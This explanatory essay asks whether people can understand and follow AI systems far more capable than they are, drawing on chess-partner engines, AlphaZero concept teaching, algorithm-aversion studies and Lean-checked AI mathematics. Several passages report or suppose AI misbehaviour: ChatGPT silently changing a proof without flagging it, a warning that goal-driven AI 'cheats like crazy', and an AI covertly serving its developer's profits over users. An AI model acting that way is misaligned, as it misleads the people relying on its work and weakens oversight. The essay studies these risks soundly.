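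In one version of the game, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner would make it, and the partners couldn't consult each other. A brilliant move was therefore useless if the weak partner had to follow it up and didn't see how. The researchers built three engines that accounted for the partner's likely moves, and paired each with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia.

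The best of the three engines won 66.5% of the available points in the team game, counting a draw as half a win, but only 14% when it played alone against Leela. Its own moves in the team game were slightly worse than Leela's, reducing its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weak partner's moves reduced that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner.

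Engines that were weaker on their own therefore made better teammates. This resembles the claim about very clever leaders, but here the benefit of adapting to the partner was measured by game results rather than people's ratings. Being closer to the partner's level was not enough. In a related game where the strong partner chose the type of piece and the weak one chose the move, a team with Maia in both roles won only 40% against Leela's team.

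The best engine also set traps that the opposing team's Maia tended to fall into, so some of the gap between the two weak partners came from misleading the other side's weak player rather than helping its own.

The results also depended on the choice of partner, which Simonton's comprehension limit does not account for. The engines kept some of their advantage when paired with models of individual human players, with a median score of 53.3% across 23 models. But one of the engines failed with a different kind of program that the researchers had set to play at Maia's level. How well two players work together evidently depends on how each thinks as well as on the difference in skill. An AI could be hard for people to work with because it reasons in unfamiliar ways, even if it is only slightly more capable than they are.

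Hamade and colleagues did not test the engines with human partners, and the engines never explained their moves. They only avoided positions that their partners would mishandle, which is closer to choosing a simple plan than to explaining a complicated one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another group tried to teach people an AI system's own ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found that many human chess concepts could be read from the system's network, although it was not trained on human games, so people and AlphaZero have some concepts in common. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already share.

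Researchers searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that distinguished the plans it preferred from those it had considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn from examples of it. In one example, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

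Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports results for four grandmasters, three rated above 2700. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Agreed with AlphaZero before | Agreed with AlphaZero after |
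|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the four players found 13 of 52 moves before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. Chance alone would not often produce a difference that large, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

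One player chose AlphaZero's move on a practice puzzle, then missed a similar idea in the test, a pawn advance that gave up material for space. He rejected it because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suspect that people rank such considerations differently from AlphaZero, and that this concept may take more examples to learn. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a more familiar one.

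This is the best evidence here that people can learn ideas from a system far more capable than they are, but the conditions favoured learning. The students were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had already removed concepts that another program could not learn. Even after the lessons, the grandmasters missed more than half of the moves.

The University of Lausanne's summary of the managers study suggests that extremely intelligent people can still be seen as effective if they lead people who are almost as intelligent. Grandmasters might similarly learn from AlphaZero and pass its ideas on to weaker players. If a system were more capable than every human, the pupils closest to it in ability would be other AI systems. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, which suggests that such a chain could work,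 at least for simple maths. But something could be lost at each link, and the people at the end would have to rely on the earlier links.

### From clever people to AI

Some writers have used the limits of clever people to argue that a very intelligent AI would have limited influence. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the example of Einstein, who was much more intelligent than a cat but would have had no clever way to get an unwilling one into a carrier. A superior AI might have the same trouble getting people to cooperate.

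Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected a premise of this kind of argument in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He objected to contrasting intelligence with charisma, since charisma also comes from the brain. On this view, a system better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at explaining and persuading, and the awkward genius is a poor guide to how well it would communicate.

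The research on leaders supports Cegłowski's position less than it might seem to. Even if the downturn in ratings is real, it concerns very intelligent managers, whose patience, interests and social skills didn't develop specifically to make them understood. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI system on millions of attempts to explain something and keep what works. People can also ask the system questions when they don't understand it, which the cat in the Einstein analogy can't do.

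Yudkowsky's reply also has a gap, because he assumes that the system is better at everything. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a model became better at solving problems while its solutions became harder to check. Similarly, the chess engines that played best alone were not the best partners. Machines, like people, can be good at a task without being good at bringing others along, and which ability an AI has depends on what its developers reward.

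Factors other than a gap in intelligence may also limit an AI's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that people can only be persuaded to a limited extent, and they doubt that many people would hold long political conversations with an AI unless they were paid. An AI could therefore explain itself clearly and still fail to influence people because they didn't want to listen.

In persuasion trials conducted in writing on familiar subjects, AI systems already change people's opinions more than the most skilled people researchers have tested, so the limits of human persuaders are not limits for AI. That settles one part of this disagreement, but the trials don't show what happens when the subject is too difficult for the audience to understand.

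### Ideas with no short version

Some ideas are hard to understand only because nobody has explained them well yet, but others may have no simple version that keeps what matters. Suppose that an AI recommends a plan after weighing 1,000 equally important considerations, of which 530 favour the plan and 470 count against it. Someone who hears 11 of them at random will find that most favour the plan only about 58% of the time. To get the right answer 95% of the time, they would have to hear roughly 430.

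The AI could offer the three most appealing reasons as its explanation. Each would be true, but an opponent could find three equally good reasons against the plan. The AI could instead report the totals, 530 to 470, which would be short and accurate. The listener would then understand the form of the argument but have to trust the AI about its contents.

Hamade and colleagues think some chess moves have no succinct explanation, for a reason from the theory of computation. For problems in the class NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Researchers believe that deciding who wins a chess-like game, on boards of any size, is outside this class. If so, the only full justification for some winning moves is an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. However, this argument concerns the hardest cases and gives little indication of how common they are in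 real games or in business and government.

Schut and colleagues had a related difficulty in naming AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them. They describe one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone choose a move. The grandmasters learned from examples instead. A person can evidently learn part of an idea that nobody can put into a sentence, much as an experienced doctor recognises an illness before being able to list the signs. This takes time and considerable prior skill.

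Asking questions can sometimes replace a short explanation. In an interactive proof, a method from computer science, a weak checker asks a powerful prover unpredictable questions and becomes almost certain of an answer that probably has no short written proof. The method needs a precisely stated problem, and few decisions about people or money are stated that precisely. Even where it works, the checker learns that the answer is right but not why.

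## Whether people follow an AI they do not understand

People may act on an answer they learn is right even if they don't know why it is right. Simonton's main model leaves out this possibility by counting everyone who can't understand the leader as neutral. An AI that nobody could understand would have influence only if people had other reasons to accept its guidance.

### Other grounds for acceptance

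Most patients can't judge their surgeon's choice of operation. A patient may agree to it because the surgeon has done it hundreds of times and nearly everyone recovered. Patients need no medical knowledge to understand that record, but it applies only to similar cases. After 100 operations without a death, we can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 operations without a death.

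The patient could also ask a second surgeon to look at the scans. This works even if the first surgeon has no record, as long as the second is competent and doesn't simply defer to the first. The check also has to cover the right point, because confirming that an operation is safe doesn't confirm that the patient needs it.

Airline passengers rarely look up their pilot's record or ask for a second opinion. They rely on the authority that licensed the pilot and the airline that hired him. An institution's endorsement saves people the work of checking, but they have to trust the institution, and the institution has to understand what it is endorsing.

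Finally, people may have no alternative. A villager with one doctor within a day's travel will probably take that doctor's advice, whatever she thinks of it. A leader whom people depend on can have a great deal of influence despite poor ratings, so compliance alone does not show that people think well of the leader.

We can add these grounds to Simonton's main model. Suppose that people who can't follow the leader give a fraction t of the support given by people who can. The score becomes

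2F(z) − F(z − d) − 1 + tF(z − d).

For an AI far more intelligent than everyone, F(z) and F(z − d) are both almost 1, so the score is t. The table compares this with the highest score a human leader could get under Simonton's comprehension limit of one standard deviation.

| Support from people who cannot follow (t) | IQ of the best human leader | That leader's score | Score of an AI far above everyone |
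|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | .19 | .00 |
| 0.25 | 124 | .35 | .25 |
| 0.5 | 130 | .53 | .50 |
| 0.75 | 141 | .75 | .75 |

Once people give half support to leaders they don't understand, the AI almost matches the best human leader. But the table assumes they would give an AI as much benefit of the doubt as they give a person.

### Advice from an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this assumption in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's or a person's forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. Before choosing, some saw how the model's earlier forecasts had turned out, some saw how the person's had, and others saw both or neither.

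The model was more accurate than the people. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Seeing an accurate algorithm perform can therefore make people less willing to use it, because even an accurate algorithm makes some visible errors.

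Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

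The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the earlier experiments, people were put off mainly by watching the model, whereas Logg and her colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and quickly lose it. Keeping some control also seems to matter, since Dietvorst and his co-authors reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

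### Explanation when accuracy stays the same

These experiments don't show whether understanding matters once people know how well a system performs. To test that, researchers have to vary how much people understand while keeping the system's answers the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, where participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the formula behind each prediction, and others saw only the prediction.

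People who saw a model's short formula understood it better, as they were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

Accuracy, by contrast, did affect how much people relied on a model. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the accuracy participants were told to expect and the accuracy they observed, and both affected how often participants changed their answers to match the model's.

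In more personal matters, understanding seems to be more important. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making Sense of Recommendations*, found that a computer was better than friends and family at predicting which jokes people would find funny. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought they understood human recommendations better.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found something similar in medicine. Their participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decision-making, and this made them prefer doctors to algorithms. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use it. The surgeon's patient may therefore be following someone she only believes she understands, and people may be less willing to accept an AI because they don't believe they understand it.

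Current language models can easily give people that belief. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

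If these results also hold for much more capable systems, people may follow an AI too readily because its explanations sound clear. But both studies used questions with known answers, and neither tested what happens when nobody in the audience can follow even a good explanation.

### Proofs checked by a computer

Mathematicians now face that situation. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Many of the manuscripts are over 100 pages long, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the model achieved, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

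Some of the results were independently checked in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write definitions, a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a proof with no gaps or added assumptions, readers can be almost certain that the formal theorem is true without understanding the proof or trusting its author.

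At the release, 127 of the solved problems, about a third, had code of this kind. OpenAI promised to add more, and by late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also corrected 14 other papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company credits its own audit with finding the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign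 error.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

A Lean proof guarantees the theorem in the code, but it need not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a simple polynomial:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

ChatGPT was given a faulty written proof that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked to turn it into Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because this product is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

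The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, announced in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong.

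According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can then trust the result and still learn the wrong reasons for it from the paper. Someone also has to read the formal theorem and confirm that it states the intended problem, since the kernel checks only what follows from the definitions it is given.

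### How mathematicians received the results

Some mathematicians were impressed well before they could have digested the papers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly have won a human a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, 2026). Others could not get through the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

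Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Readers evidently gave the papers some attention because of OpenAI's record, despite the style. Style has also become a worse guide to quality. Fields medalist Terence Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to be recognizable by their bad writing, but AI systems sound convincing whether they are right or wrong.

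The Lean certificate gave mathematicians a better reason to keep trying to follow the Navier–Stokes proof, as they have been doing since September. Hindustan Times credits the certificate for their confidence that the effort is worthwhile. In October, OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. They want to be convinced it is correct before they release it, and outsiders have little reason to accept the claim until then.

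Endorsement played a smaller part. OpenAI consulted AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group of nine prominent mathematicians, about how to publish the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* quotes the group as describing the release as the beginning of human understanding of the work, not its completion.

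Some people who believed an AI's result still wanted to understand it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's released model, found the first proof of one conjecture in late September. Bañuelos (2026) recounts in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study and a colleague then spent ten days understanding and rewriting the proof. OpenAI published its own proof four hours before they published theirs, which Kogler says is much better. Bañuelos also describes amateurs who used another mathematician's method to get AI results they do not understand.

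The release also drew plenty of hostility. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the claim that it advances the subject and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. But the association also objected to the company's disregard for the advisory group's recommendations, and other critics complained about secrecy and about young researchers losing years of work. A mathematician working on the Navier–Stokes problem suspects that the model drew on his unpublished ideas, which OpenAI denies. Clearly written papers would have provoked much of this anger too, so the anger does not by itself show how much people objected to the papers being hard to understand.

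Mathematicians could believe a theorem because of its certificate while thinking poorly of the paper and the company behind it. A study of AI leaders would likewise have to measure people's opinion of the AI separately from the AI's results.

### AI in charge of people

Gombolay and colleagues (2015) ran a laboratory experiment on assembly work in which either a person or a robot decided who did which task. The robot allocated tasks better than the human workers did, and people preferred to let it decide. They still valued human teammates more than robotic ones. The work was simple and its results were visible, so the participants had good reason to accept the robot's decisions without knowing how it made them.

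People's opinions of an algorithm also depend on the kind of decision it makes. Min Kyung Lee (2018) described managers' decisions to participants and attributed them to either a person or an algorithm. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling, participants rated the two equally fair and trustworthy. When the task seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring or evaluating workers, they rated the algorithm less fair and trusted it less. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, so there were no team results to compare with their ratings.

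In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. The appointment does not yet provide much evidence, because Albanians' opinions of Diella are hard to separate from their opinions of Rama and of corruption in public contracts, and no comparable ministry has a less capable AI as its minister.

Neither experiment varied how capable the AI was, so they can't show whether ratings fall as the gap in ability between an AI and its followers widens. Researchers could adapt Weidmann and colleagues' lottery by assigning teams at random to weaker and stronger AI managers, then compare the workers' ratings with the teams' scores. To isolate the effect of understanding, they would also have to tell some teams how well their AI had done before and explain its plan to some of them.

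### Why goals are harder to check than answers

A reader who doubts a mathematical proof can look for a faulty step, because the theorem states what the proof has to establish. Few decisions about people have such a clear standard. If an AI recommends closing a town's hospital, accountants can check its forecast of the savings. But to check whether closure serves the town's interests, someone must first decide how much a longer journey matters compared with better specialist care, and the residents will disagree about that.

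A record of results is also better evidence of competence than of motives. A surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations to healthy patients will have an excellent record, because healthy patients tend to recover. Similarly, an AI that serves its users and one that serves its developer's profits will give the same advice whenever the two interests coincide, so no number of such cases can distinguish them. Their advice differs only when the interests conflict, which may be rare, and a far more capable adviser might recognise those occasions before its users do.

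An independent check has the same weak point that Bastounis and colleagues found in mathematics, which is the translation from ordinary language into code. They argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns the worst cases, so it gives little indication of how often translations fail in practice. But mathematical language is unusually precise, whereas nobody has an agreed formal definition of "fair" or "in the town's interest" for a checker to use.

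Tao warns in Live Science that AI systems with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. A system can meet every condition its users wrote down and still not do what they wanted, and the users may find this out only if they can follow what it is doing.

The dispute over the manuscripts was also partly about goals. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new understanding, as Hindustan Times reported. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Lean certificates for all 372 groups of results would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of mathematical research.

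The penalty for being hard to understand is therefore most likely to persist when an AI chooses the aims and not just the means. Drivers follow a navigation app without knowing how it found the route, but they chose the destination and will notice if they end up somewhere else. A leader often chooses the aims, and if followers can't check whether those aims match their own, they can reasonably withhold support until they understand the reasoning. A good record on other questions should not fully reassure them.

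People may still follow an AI they do not understand. Voters often support candidates whose plans they have never studied, because those candidates seem to share their values, and a fluent AI could give the same impression. Dependence could also keep people following an AI whose aims they doubt. A company whose staff no longer know how to plan deliveries will use the AI's schedule even if no one there trusts it.
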